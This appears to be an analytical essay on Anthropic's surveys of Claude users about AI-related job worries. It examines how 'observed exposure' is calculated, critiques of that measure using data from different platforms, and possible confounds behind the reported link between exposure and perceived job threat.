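*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, used similar methods to study the same subject. A chatbot interviewed 1,058 American adults about AI's economic impact, and a language model extracted themes from the transcripts and from 122,191 Reddit quotes. The researchers then compared both sets of themes with those in authoritative policy reports. The model found many of the themes in the reports and some additional ones.

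This is encouraging for learning what people worry about, but less so for learning how many share each worry, because a model can find every important theme and still misjudge a good share of the individuals. Liu and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to traditional research, mainly for exploring a topic early on. Eleven policy researchers who tried a prototype saw it as a quick and rough input to their work. The method also keeps the quotes behind each theme so that a person can inspect them. Anthropic similarly had Claude identify quotes about job threat.

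To correct a model's percentages, researchers usually have people label a random sample of the interviews without seeing the model's answers. If the model flags 6.85% of that sample and the human readers flag 5%, researchers can subtract 1.85 points from the model's figure for all the interviews. They can do the same within groups of occupations, which would also correct for a model that flags programmers more often than teachers for similar answers. The sample has to be fairly large, because at a rate of 5%, a thousand interviews contain only about 50 people who feel threatened. The human readers would also have to agree on how to label answers with words like "eventually".

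Asking respondents to confirm the labels assigned to their answers would be cheaper but less reliable, because people in Sepulvado's experiment readily agreed with the chatbot.

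## How Anthropic measured the work Claude does in each occupation

To find out whether people worried more in occupations where Claude did more of the work, Anthropic needed a measure of Claude's work in each occupation. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) had introduced such a measure, called observed exposure, on 5 March, seven weeks before the April report, and calculated it for about 800 American occupations.

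The April report describes observed exposure as the percentage of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. The March definition also weights tasks by time and automation, and it excludes some use.

### From tasks to occupations

The measure builds on a 2023 study in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes. A task is rated 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, such as tools to look up information or process images, and 0 if it could not do this even with such software. Researchers call this rating β. The average β of an occupation's tasks is its theoretical exposure.

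The rating of 0.5 is a convention. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which builds its own index from the same categories, notes that this weight is not an empirical quantity. The ratings are also old, and assume a model that can take in only 2,000 words at a time and has no access to recent facts.

Massenkoff and McCrory use β as a filter. A task counts only if its rating is at least 0.5 and it came up often enough in Claude's work-related traffic, which they sampled in August and November 2025. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compare several exposure measures and restate the formula behind this one. They give the minimum as 100 queries, or 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a total of about four million queries. The score *s* of a single task is

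*s* = 0, if *n* < 100 or β < 0.5;

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *a*, otherwise.

Here *n* is the number of queries that involve the task, and *a* is the share of its use that is automated, from 0 to 1. Use counts as automated if people hand the whole task to Claude, or if a company has built Claude into its software through the API. A task that people always work through with Claude scores 0.5, one that they always hand over scores 1, and an even mix scores 0.75.

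The observed exposure *E* of an occupation with *k* tasks is the average of the task scores, weighted by time:

*E* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ.

Each *w* is the fraction of working time that the task takes up, so the weights add up to 1.

The number of queries affects a task's score only by determining whether the task reaches the 100-query threshold. A task with 99 queries scores 0, and one with 100 scores at least 0.5. A task with 100,000 queries scores no higher than one with 100 if people use Claude for both in the same way. The score therefore measures how many parts of a job people use Claude for, but it is a poor measure of how much of each part Claude does.

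### An invented job

Suppose a payroll clerk's time divides up as follows.

| Share of time | Tasks | Score | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Entering hours and producing payslips, which Claude does alone | 1 | 40 points |
| 20% | Writing to employees, with Claude's help | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 25% | Checking tax codes, which a model could speed up but for which nobody uses Claude | 0 | 0 points |
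| 15% | Settling disputes in person, which a model could not speed up enough | 0 | 0 points |

The clerk's observed exposure is 50%. Theoretical exposure is 85% if every feasible task counts fully, or 72.5% if checking tax codes would need extra software, because that task's β would then be 0.5.

An observed exposure of 50% does not mean that Claude has taken over half the job. An occupation in which people use Claude for every task, but always work through the task with it, would also score 50%. The payroll clerk has the same score but much more reason to worry, because an employer could cut 40% of the clerk's hours without losing any work that still needs a person.

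A task gets its full score if a small minority of payroll clerks produce enough queries, even if the rest have never tried Claude, so 50% does not mean that half of all payroll clerks use it either. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) calls the measure a hybrid because the theoretical ratings help determine it, and warns that it cannot serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

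### Scores of real occupations

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5%. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, lists customer service representatives next, at 70.1%, followed by data entry workers at 67.1%. Programmers rank first because people use Claude heavily for coding. Customer service representatives rank high because their main tasks increasingly appear in traffic from the programming interface, which companies use to run automated systems.

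Occupations that score zero employ 30% of American workers, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics, because their tasks came up too rarely to reach the threshold. Most other occupations score low too. Steele and Cruz give an average of 8% across occupations, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so a ten-point gap is large for most pairs of jobs.

The observed exposure scores are far below the theoretical ratings. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Programmers score much higher, but the category's average includes other occupations and gives more weight to larger ones. Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed exposure to grow towards the theoretical figure as models improve and more people use them. The observed scores are from late 2025 and have very likely risen since.

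The law, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all keep people from using AI for a task it could speed up. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave authorising drug refills the full rating of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

But the gap between 33% and 94% in computing jobs comes partly from how observed exposure is defined, and it makes Claude's reach look smaller than it is. If everyone in those jobs used Claude for every task but always worked through the task with it, observed exposure would still be only 50%.

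Theoretical and observed exposure match more closely on which tasks are suitable for AI. Tasks with a β of 1 accounted for 68% of Claude's recorded use, and tasks with a β of 0 for only 3%. The filter discards that 3% of use, a small loss that will grow if people increasingly use newer models for things that a model of early 2023 could not do.

### Choices within the measure

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involved a judgement call. They had to decide how much use is enough, how much more automation should count than augmentation, and how to handle tasks that closely resemble each other. They split the queries among such tasks. They tried many combinations of these choices and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed.

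That is reassuring about the ranking of occupations by exposure, but the 1.3-point rise in perceived job threat for every ten points of exposure also depends on the size of the scores. If another reasonable set of choices halved every score, the ranking would stay the same but the reported rise would be 2.6 points.

The time weights are also uncertain, though they seem to matter less. Anthropic's researchers had earlier asked a language model to estimate how people divide their working time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) used another method and found that people spread their time somewhat more evenly across their tasks. Steele and Cruz write that Massenkoff and McCrory reported that their results were not sensitive to this weighting.

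The formula also doesn't account for how well Claude does the task. A task that people hand over whole gets the full score even if Claude often fails at it. In January 2026 Anthropic had tried a measure of exposure that included Claude's success rate, and found that it changed which jobs appeared exposed. Leaving out success has some merit in a study of fear, since people may also feel threatened by a tool that does their work badly if their employer buys it anyway.

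### Who uses Claude and what AI can do

The main objection to observed exposure is that it reflects who uses Claude as well as what AI does. A task can fall below the threshold because AI doesn't help with it or because the people who do it don't use Claude.

Suppose two occupations have 100,000 workers each, and Claude does a certain task equally well in both. In the first, 10,000 people use Claude for the task, and in the second, 100 do. If one query per 50 users ends up in Anthropic's sample, the task gets 200 queries in the first occupation and scores at least 0.5, but gets only two in the second and scores zero. The size of an occupation also affects the score, because a task that only a few thousand people in the country perform is unlikely to reach 100 queries, however useful Claude is for it.

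An occupation can score zero even if some of its workers use AI, as a national survey of American workers confirms. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which summarizes results from the survey, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. In an earlier round, about 12% of workers in personal services, a group that includes cooks and other kitchen staff, had used it at work in the past month. Some of them may have used ChatGPT or another company's product, which Anthropic's records would not include.

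*What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that measures based on chat records tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. In data from OpenAI, more than 15% of chats were classified as editing written materials or documents, but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations whose task lists include this activity. When a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract, the chat may therefore raise the score for editors and leave the score for lawyers unchanged.

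*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats usage data as an important outside check on theoretical ratings but not as a substitute for them, because the data depend on the platform and on who has adopted it. Steele and Cruz built their own measure from both Claude and ChatGPT data, since people use the two products differently.

### A test with data from different platforms

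In *Who Uses AI?* (May 2026), Yin and Ogut of Northwestern University test how much the choice of platform matters. They start from the difference between Claude's users and American workers. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US jobs but accounted for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer products and 52% of those through the programming interface, which they call the enterprise channel. Food preparation makes up 8.8% of jobs but accounted for only 0.7% of consumer conversations.

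They then ran the same statistical analysis with ten different exposure scores. Three were versions of Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, five came directly from the occupations' shares of Claude conversations at different times, and two came from Microsoft's Copilot. The analysis compared how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations, using 13.1 million records for 2015 to 2024 from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. If exposure were a fixed property of an occupation, the ten results should have been similar.

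When exposure was measured with Anthropic's published scores, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a fall in employment of 0.14 percentage points. When it was measured with shares of consumer conversations, the fall was 0.12 points using Claude data from December 2024 and 0.22 points using data from February 2026. The 2026 estimate is 1.9 times the 2024 estimate, although the two differ only in when Anthropic collected the conversations.

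The sign changed when Yin and Ogut applied Massenkoff and McCrory's general recipe to the consumer and enterprise data separately:

| Claude data from | Consumer channel | Enterprise channel |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 |
| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 |

The estimates are percentage-point changes in employment for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. None of the three enterprise estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only one of the three consumer estimates is significant at the 5% level. The consumer data suggest a small decline in employment and the enterprise data suggest none, but this doesn't show that AI destroys jobs when consumers use it and creates them when companies do. The difference in sign also depends on how exposure is calculated, because using simple shares of enterprise conversations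 gave clear declines of about 0.15 points.

Yin and Ogut also tried to correct for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's score by its overrepresentation (its share of conversations divided by its share of jobs). For Anthropic's published measure, this shrank the estimated fall in employment from 0.139 to 0.010 points, or by 93%. For Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, it shrank the estimate by 42%.

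They found a similar effect on official ten-year forecasts of job growth. One standard deviation more exposure went with 0.70 points less growth before the correction and 0.38 points less after it. When they replaced the published scores with data from other sources, the result ranged from 1.50 points less growth with Copilot to 1.74 points more with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT data are available only for broad groups of occupations, but a survey in which workers reported their own AI use gave nearly the same result, 1.67 points more.

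### How far the criticism reaches

Yin and Ogut show convincingly that the source of the data matters, but the 93% correction is probably too large for the measure Anthropic published. In that measure, use above the threshold doesn't raise the score. Dividing by ten would be right if the measure weighted tasks by their share of conversations, as Yin and Ogut describe it, because ten times as many programmers on Claude would then mean a score ten times as high.

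Computing jobs as a whole are overrepresented in the consumer data by a factor of about 9.5. The programmers' 74.5% is a share of their own work, so it would barely change if the number of programmers on Claude doubled. Dividing it by 9.5 to correct for the overrepresentation would therefore be a mistake, and would give about 8%, the average for all occupations. The selection problem affects the published scores mainly through the threshold, so it matters much more for occupations with few Claude users than for programmers.

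Other signs also suggest that the reweighting does not quite fit the published scores. Yin and Ogut report that it moved customer service representatives up by 145 ranks, but Anthropic's list already has them in second place, so they could not have risen that far.

The comparison between platforms is also imperfect because five of the ten measures required a conversion between occupation codes that removed about a third of the sample, so the sample changed along with the platform data. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether employment trends were already diverging before 2022. In one passage, none of seven measures fails the test for this, and in another, six of ten do. If the second account is correct, some of the estimated declines may reflect older trends unrelated to AI.

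### What this means for a survey of Claude users

Yin and Ogut studied employment, and their results do not show that the link between exposure and worry would reverse with other data. But in the April report, Claude's users supplied both the exposure scores and the interviews.

Claude's records are the right source for testing whether Claude users feel more threatened when other Claude users do a lot of their kind of work with it, and for that question it does no harm that the records leave out everyone else. The timing also fits, because the published scores use data from August and November 2025, just before the December interviews. Older or newer data could rank occupations differently, since the rankings shift as the user base changes. Yin and Ogut found that 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure distribution between December 2024 and February 2026.

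Conclusions about workers in general are harder to draw. A link between worry and Claude's usage records could mean that people fear for their jobs where AI is most capable, or where Claude is most popular, which is above all in programming. Programmers have high scores and are probably numerous among the respondents, so they may account for much of the link. Repeating the comparison without computing jobs could test this, as could replacing Claude's records with Copilot data or workers' own reports of how much they use AI.

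The scores can also fit individual respondents poorly. A bartender who took the interview gets an exposure of zero, even though they use Claude, perhaps to plan menus or write to suppliers. The score can be too high for customer service representatives, because it comes largely from companies' automated systems, while the survey invited only people with personal accounts. A representative who took part may never have seen such a system at work, and could feel quite safe in one of the most exposed occupations.

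## Worry about one's own job rises with Claude's use in that occupation

Anthropic's chart of the central result plots the share of respondents in each occupation who reported a perceived job threat against that occupation's observed exposure. On average, the share rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten points of exposure. People in the top quarter by exposure mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the bottom quarter.

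Web developers and software engineers were among the worried occupations, and clergy and elementary school teachers were among the unworried, according to a review of the charts in the newsletter Ninzaverse.

Only 35 of 756 occupations have an exposure of 40% or above, and 411 have an exposure of zero, according to *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, an online tabulation of Anthropic's data. So the right-hand half of the chart has a few dozen points at most, and a handful of unusually worried occupations there could change the slope of the whole line. Anthropic calls the line a simple linear fit. In the main text, it doesn't give a margin of error or say whether occupations with more respondents count for more.

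### The size of the difference

If one occupation has 70 more points of exposure than another, the line predicts that about nine more people in a hundred will feel threatened. That gap is almost the full range, since computer programmers have the highest score at 74.5%. For occupations ten points apart, the predicted difference is about 1.3 people in a hundred.

The main text gives no rates for the top and bottom quarters, but one can estimate them by combining the slope with the threefold ratio. If the rate in the bottom quarter is *r*, the rate in the top quarter is 3*r*. If the average exposure of the two quarters differs by *G* points, the slope implies

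3*r* − *r* = 0.13 × *G*, so *r* = 0.065 × *G*.

With a gap of 40 points, the rates differ by 5.2 points, which makes them 2.6% and 7.8%. The 40 points are an assumption, so it is worth trying other values:

| Gap in exposure between the quarters | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 31 points | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 40 points | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| 50 points | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| 74.5 points | 4.8% | 14.5% |

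The first row shows the largest gap possible if Anthropic divided the occupations, rather than the respondents, into quarters. Average exposure across occupations is 7.7%, so the top quarter's average cannot be more than four times that. The last row assumes the extreme case, where everyone in the top quarter is a computer programmer and everyone in the bottom quarter has zero exposure. Even then, the top quarter's rate is well below the "one fifth" who voiced concern about displacement. A rate of 20% would require a gap of 103 points between the quarters, which is impossible because the scale ends at 100.

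These estimates assume that the line passes close to the averages of the two quarters, which it might not if worry rises steeply at first and then levels off. They also assume that both statistics use the narrow measure, perceived job threat. Anthropic's wording for the quarters ("mentioned the worry") is slightly imprecise, but a threefold difference in the broader kind of worry would be hard to reconcile with what the company reported in March.

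A second chart shows the same measure by career stage and allows a rough check. Ninzaverse's author estimated the rates by eye at about 8% for early-career respondents and 4% for senior ones. The chart covers only the half of the sample whose career stage Claude could infer, but these estimates suggest that the overall rate is in single digits, as the derived figures imply.

If the overall rate is about 5%, roughly three people voiced some other concern about displacement for every one who felt an immediate threat to their own role.

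The difference between the quarters is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in Anthropic's check on people who stated their occupation outright, with about 2,200 people in each quarter, a true gap of 5.2 points would normally be measured as between 3.9 and 6.5. But this calculation treats respondents as independent, and exposure varies only between occupations. If programmers worry for some reason particular to programming, interviewing another thousand of them does not help separate that reason from exposure.

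### Why the March report found worry evenly spread

In March, Anthropic said that worry about displacement "is spread fairly evenly across job categories." This is compatible with the threefold difference in April, most likely because the March statement covers the broader kind of worry, which 18% of respondents raised.

If 13% of people in every occupation worried about displacement in general, and the people who feel an immediate threat to their own job were added to them, the total under the derived rates would be 15.6% in the bottom quarter and 20.8% in the top quarter. Someone looking at those two totals could fairly call the worry evenly spread, even though the share of people who feel an immediate threat is three times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom.

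The job categories in March were also much broader, which hides differences in exposure. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) lists average observed exposure for large occupational groups: 35.8% for computing and mathematics, 34.3% for office work, 19.2% for arts and media, and 18.2% for education. According to the April line, computing and education should differ by only 2.3 points in perceived job threat, while cooks, who have zero exposure, should differ from computer programmers by 9.7. Some of the March categories, such as freelancers, entrepreneurs and employees of institutions, describe how people are employed rather than what they do. A freelancer may be a web developer or a piano teacher, so differences in exposure would average out even more.

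Claude also followed different instructions in the two analyses, so the two classifiers may have made different mistakes. Anthropic could check this by applying the April classifier to the March job categories and the March classifier to detailed occupations. The difference in what the analyses measured is enough to reconcile the two statements, but differences between the classifiers may also have contributed to the discrepancy.

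The March report found that experience of displacement varied widely by job. Among freelance creatives, 17% said they were already experiencing economic insecurity from AI, while only 4% of all respondents had seen displacement firsthand. Rates were low among employees of institutions, especially academics.

### Do people's intuitions track usage?

Anthropic concludes from the April results that "people's intuitions track the usage data". If this means that people in occupations with more Claude use are more likely to feel threatened, it restates the correlation. But Anthropic also describes the pattern as consistent with people being broadly aware of AI's spread and its possible effects, which is a claim about why they worry.

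People seem to have a reasonable idea of how much AI can do in their line of work. When Anthropic later asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, those in occupations with higher observed exposure gave higher estimates. Users' estimates were consistently higher than the exposure scores, possibly because the survey reached people who use AI more than others in their occupation.

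It is less clear whether that awareness makes them worry. Freelance creatives don't fit this explanation well. Observed exposure in arts and media is within one point of that in education, which predicts practically no difference in perceived threat, yet freelance creatives reported a great deal of insecurity and academics very little. An illustrator can lose commissions because clients have started using another company's image generator. Claude's records would not show this, because they measure how much of an occupation's work people do with Claude, not how much competition its members face.

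"Track" also implies a closer connection than the figures show. If the rates fall in equal steps from the top quarter to the bottom, they are in the proportion 3 : 2⅓ : 1⅔ : 1. The top quarter then accounts for three eighths of the people who feel threatened, and the less exposed half of the sample for a third. In its June report, Anthropic described the worries as "concentrated" in early-career workers and the occupations where Claude does the most work, which is too strong for this distribution.

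Most people in highly exposed occupations did not say that their job was at risk. With a 40-point gap between the quarters, the line predicts a rate of at most about 12% for computer programmers, the most exposed occupation. The rest may have felt safe, expected trouble only later, or not mentioned the risk.

### News about programming jobs

People can worry about their jobs because of what they read, without noticing any change at work. Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and other large technology companies have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025. Programmers are more likely than most people to have followed that news, and they also use Claude more. The news could therefore produce a correlation between use and worry even if using Claude had no effect on how anyone felt.

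Programmers' worry cannot have come from seeing themselves at the top of Anthropic's ranking of exposed occupations, because Anthropic published it in March 2026, about three months after the interviews. But they could have seen Anthropic's earlier reports, which had already shown how heavily people used Claude for programming, or the plentiful other coverage.

How much could programmers affect the slope by themselves? In Anthropic's later survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics. Suppose the share was the same in December, and that average exposure was 36% in computing jobs and 10% in all others, with a standard deviation of 12 points within each group. Suppose also that 10% of people in computing felt threatened and 4% of everyone else, regardless of the exposure of their particular job. A line fitted to all these people would have a slope of

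(0.3 × 0.7 × 26 × 6) / (0.3 × 0.7 × 26² + 12²) ≈ 0.115,

where 26 is the difference in exposure and 6 the difference in worry. Perceived threat would therefore appear to rise by about 1.1 points for every ten points of exposure, close to the 1.3 that Anthropic reported, although exposure made no difference within either group. The effect would be different if the line gave every occupation equal weight, because computing would then contribute only a small number of points, though several of them would be far to the right.

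The April report's result on pay and productivity held when Anthropic left out computing jobs. Anthropic describes no such test for job threat in the main text, so it is unclear from the published figures whether programmers account for most of the link between worry and Claude's use.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American workers, who estimated the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. Software developers who used AI at work gave an average of 26.4%, slightly above the 25% average for all workers who used it. Lawyers who used AI gave an average of 10.9%. The survey included only 228 developers and 69 lawyers, so these averages are imprecise, but they are some evidence against the idea that programmers are exceptionally frightened compared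 with other users of AI.

### Differences in country and age

Exposed occupations may also have more respondents from countries where people worry more, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole threefold difference between the top and bottom quarters. In the March figures, concern about jobs and the economy ranged from 15.9% in Central Asia to 24.6% in North America. Even if everyone in the top quarter lived in North America and everyone in the bottom quarter in Central Asia, the top quarter would worry only about one and a half times as often. Fear for one's own job would have to vary much more between regions than concern about the economy does to produce a threefold difference. Anthropic has not published perceived job threat by region.

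Career stage, similarly, cannot account for the result alone, and it probably accounts for very little of it. The chart by career stage suggests that early-career respondents feel threatened twice as often as senior ones. If so, the top quarter's rate would be double the bottom quarter's only if the top were all juniors and the bottom all seniors. With a more realistic mix, in which juniors make up 60% of the top quarter and 40% of the bottom one, the rates would be 6.4% and 5.6%.

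Other differences between workers are harder to rule out as explanations. In Anthropic's labour-market study, American workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. They were also older and more often women. Claude's users may not follow the same pattern, since only 12% of the respondents in Anthropic's later survey were women. Still, well-educated people may well read more about AI or find it easier to describe a threat to their work, and either would raise the rate of reported worry in exposed occupations. Anthropic's comparison does not adjust for education or pay.

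### Readiness to talk about work

A higher rate in one occupation may only mean that its members talked about work more. If worry were equally common everywhere, worried people in the most exposed quarter would have to be three times as likely to mention it for the threefold difference to appear.

That would be a large difference, partly because the chart includes only people whose occupation Claude could infer. Someone who talked only about recipes or a divorce would not appear. The people who stated their occupation outright should be even more alike in how much they said about work. This makes it less likely that readiness to talk about work explains the whole gap, but does not rule it out, because a teacher can mention the school in passing and spend the rest of the interview on something else.

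Hartley and colleagues asked all their respondents the same question, so their result does not depend on who happens to bring up the subject. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21% on average, compared with 16% for workers in less exposed ones. The researchers recruited from an ordinary survey panel and measured exposure with the theoretical ratings from 2023, which do not depend on who uses Claude. The link between exposure and fear therefore also appears outside Anthropic's data.

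The relationship looks much weaker in the American survey, where 21% is only 1.3 times 16%. This is partly because Hartley and colleagues compared the more exposed half of workers with the less exposed half, while Anthropic compared the top and bottom quarters. The American survey also averaged probabilities, whereas Anthropic measured the share of people who reported a threat. If many people in every occupation give a small probability, the averages will be fairly close even when strong fear is much more common in some occupations. The five-point gap in the American survey is about as large as the one derived above for Claude's users, but this is a coincidence, because one is a difference in average probability and the other a difference in the share of people.

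Some of the American gap may also arise because exposed occupations have more people who use AI at work. Users gave an average probability of 25%, compared with 18% for non-users. This could not have happened in the December interviews, where everyone used Claude.

### Occupations and individuals

Even if exposure does make an occupation more worried, the people in it who use Claude the most need not be the ones who worry. The pattern among individuals could even run the other way. In this invented example, heavy users are less worried than light users in both occupations:

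| | Heavy users who feel threatened | Light users who feel threatened | Share of heavy users | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 8% | 14% | 80% | 9.2% |
| Teachers | 2% | 4% | 20% | 3.6% |

Workers in the occupation with more heavy users are still more worried on average. A chart of worry against Claude use by occupation would slope upwards, and a reader might wrongly conclude that using Claude more makes a person more afraid.

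The evidence on individuals is mixed. Hartley and colleagues found that among Americans who used AI at work, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing one's job to it. They compared people within the same broad occupational group and adjusted for age, education, gender and race. News about programmers cannot easily explain this, because light and heavy users in the same occupation would both see it. The researchers think people learn from using AI how much of their work it can do. Respondents' choice of tasks fits this explanation fairly well. Among the more fearful half of AI users, 16.9% used it for programming and 33.9% for writing, compared with 12.8% and 48.5% among the less fearful half. But people who are already afraid may also use AI more to keep up, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

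In Anthropic's later survey, by contrast, users who handed more of their tasks entirely to AI were more optimistic about how AI would affect their job security over the next year. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and someone can spend many hours with AI without handing it whole tasks. Still, the April chart doesn't show that a programmer who gives Claude more work than a colleague does is also more worried about losing the job.

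## Who worried more, and who said they gained

Roughly 8% of early-career respondents and 4% of senior ones felt that AI threatened their own job, according to Ninzaverse's reading of the chart. In the main text, Anthropic says only that the early-career group was "much more likely" to be concerned.

Claude could infer a career stage for about half of the respondents, roughly 40,000 people, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Business owners in the senior group might explain some of the gap, because no employer can replace them. If owners made up a third of that group and none of them felt threatened, the rate among the other seniors would be 6%. If owners made up half, that rate would be 8% and there would be no gap.

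Students without jobs have the opposite effect on the comparison. If they made up a quarter of the early-career group and none of them reported a threat, nearly 11% of the rest would have reported one.

The difference in worry between early-career workers and others is probably real. When Anthropic asked users directly in a later survey, early-career workers were again the most concerned about losing their jobs. They also gave higher estimates than other groups of how much of their work AI could do, while many of the more experienced respondents said AI lacks judgement and management skills. Some early-career workers may also have noticed that employers were hiring fewer beginners.

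### Richer regions worried more

On the broad measure from March, the share of respondents concerned about jobs and the economy ranged from 15.9% in Central Asia to 24.6% in North America. The Central Asian figure is the least certain. If it came from 500 respondents, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between about 13% and 19%.

People in poorer regions were also more likely to have no worries about AI, which accounts for part of the difference. Anthropic gives the share of people with no worries for six regions. The third column below shows the share worried about jobs divided by the share with at least one worry.

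| Region | Raised jobs or the economy | No concern about AI | Raised jobs, among those with any concern | Not positive about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 24.6% | 8% | 27% | 34.5% |
| Oceania | 24.3% | 8% | 26% | 35.5% |
| Western Europe | 22.5% | 9% | 25% | 35.6% |
| South Asia | 21.5% | 17% | 26% | 30.8% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18.2% | 18% | 22% | 24.2% |
| Central Asia | 15.9% | 17% | 19% | 31.1% |

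Among people who worried about anything, South Asians were about as likely to mention jobs as North Americans were. Limiting the comparison to this group also narrows the gap between North America and both sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia, but doesn't close it.

The last column comes from a separate rating, in which Claude scored each interview's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7. 67% of respondents scored 5 or more, and the share was at least 60% in every country. Anthropic's chart labels the other third "negative", though it apparently includes people with a neutral score of 4.

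Regions with more concern about jobs tended to have less positive attitudes toward AI. The correlation is about 0.73 across all twelve regions and about 0.87 without Central Asia. Among individuals too, concern about jobs and the economy predicted attitude better than any other worry. This doesn't show that fear for jobs turns people against AI, since people who dislike AI for other reasons may be readier to believe that it will destroy jobs. Claude also judged both concern and attitude from the same conversation, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

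Anthropic suggests several reasons for the regional pattern. Claude's users in poorer countries may be unusually keen early adopters, and people there may see new technology as a way to get ahead. AI may also be less visible in their daily work, and they may have more immediate economic troubles. The hopes people expressed fit the idea that they see technology as a way to get ahead fairly well. Respondents in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely than others to want AI's help in starting a business, often because they lacked the money to hire staff or the connections to raise funds.

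### Both the slowest and the fastest felt threatened

Anthropic found a U-shaped relationship between how much AI sped up people's work and how much they felt it threatened their own jobs. People whom AI had slowed down reported a relatively high level of threat. Among everyone else, the threat rose steadily with the speedup, and according to Ninzaverse, the "much faster" group reported the highest threat of all.

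The left side of the U is a single bar that probably represents few people. Only about 3% of respondents, or 2,400 people, reported a neutral or negative effect on their productivity, and probably only a fraction of them lost speed. If the bar represented 800 people and showed a rate of 8%, the margin of error would be about two points either way. The rise on the right is better supported because it extends over several bars.

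Anthropic explains the left side by pointing to creative workers. Some artists and writers found AI too rigid to help with their work, but feared that its spread through their field would make work harder to find. Both can be true, since an illustrator's clients may find AI good enough for their needs even if the illustrator doesn't find it useful.

If this is right, the slowdown itself may have little to do with the fear. For example, if 40% of the people in the leftmost bar did creative work, and 15% of those creative workers felt threatened compared with an ordinary 4% of the others, the bar would stand at 8.4%. This would be true even if creative workers who gained speed were just as frightened as those who lost it.

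Other explanations don't depend on artists. People who resent AI may be inclined to say both that it wastes their time and that it will take their job. Some respondents felt their employers had imposed AI on them. Employees who struggle with a tool their boss insists on have some reason to worry about how the boss compares them with it.

For the right side, Anthropic offers an economic explanation: if the time a person's tasks require is shrinking quickly, the future of the role becomes less certain. How much less certain depends on how much of the job has sped up. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the time needed to produce the same output falls to

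1 − *f* + *f*/*s*

of what it was. The accountant who cut a two-hour task to 15 minutes did it eight times faster. If that task took up a tenth of the working week, the accountant now needs 91% of the old hours. If AI sped up four fifths of the week by as much, the figure would be 30%.

Ninzaverse raises the question of what happens to the other four workers if one becomes five times faster. They lose their jobs if the employer wants the same amount of work as before, but cheaper work can attract more customers. To keep all the accountants busy, demand would have to grow by 10% in the first case and more than triple in the second. The December interviews contain no information on demand, so they cannot show whether the people with the largest speedups are right to be afraid.

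Believing that AI is very capable could also lead someone to give both answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers and Anthropic staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was very similar in the two groups, although over half of the staff and only 5% of the workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. So people seem to connect what AI can do in their own job with what will happen to jobs in general. But the same person makes both predictions, and someone who expects a great deal from AI will give a high answer to both.

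Occupation could also explain some of the rise. Programmers probably reported many of the largest speedups, and they had followed more news about layoffs in their field than most people. Comparing programmers with one another would show whether speedup matters apart from occupation. In their American survey, Hartley and colleagues found more fear among heavier users within the same broad occupational group, which supports Anthropic's explanation. But in Anthropic's later survey, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their job security, which complicates that explanation.

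The chart shows how much faster people said AI had made them, not how often they used it, so it doesn't support Ninzaverse's conclusion that the people most worried about AI are those who use it most. Someone who uses Claude once a week for a task that used to take a whole day could be at the far right of the chart.

### What an average of 5.1 means

The average productivity rating, 5.1 out of 7, is easy to misread because the scale's neutral point, "no change", is 2 instead of the usual 4. The average is 62% of the way from "no change" to the top, equivalent to about 5.9 on an ordinary seven-point scale.

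The rating cannot be converted into hours or output, because nothing guarantees that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. It also presumably leaves out the 42% of respondents who gave no clear indication. If all of them had experienced no change, the average would be

0.58 × 5.1 + 0.42 × 2 ≈ 3.8,

which is closer to a moderate gain than to the "substantially more productive" that a 5 stands for. That is a pessimistic assumption, since many of them will have gained something without mentioning it.

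About 95% of the people who got a rating reported a gain. That share is high partly because most people who found Claude useless would have stopped using it before December, and so would not have been in the sample.

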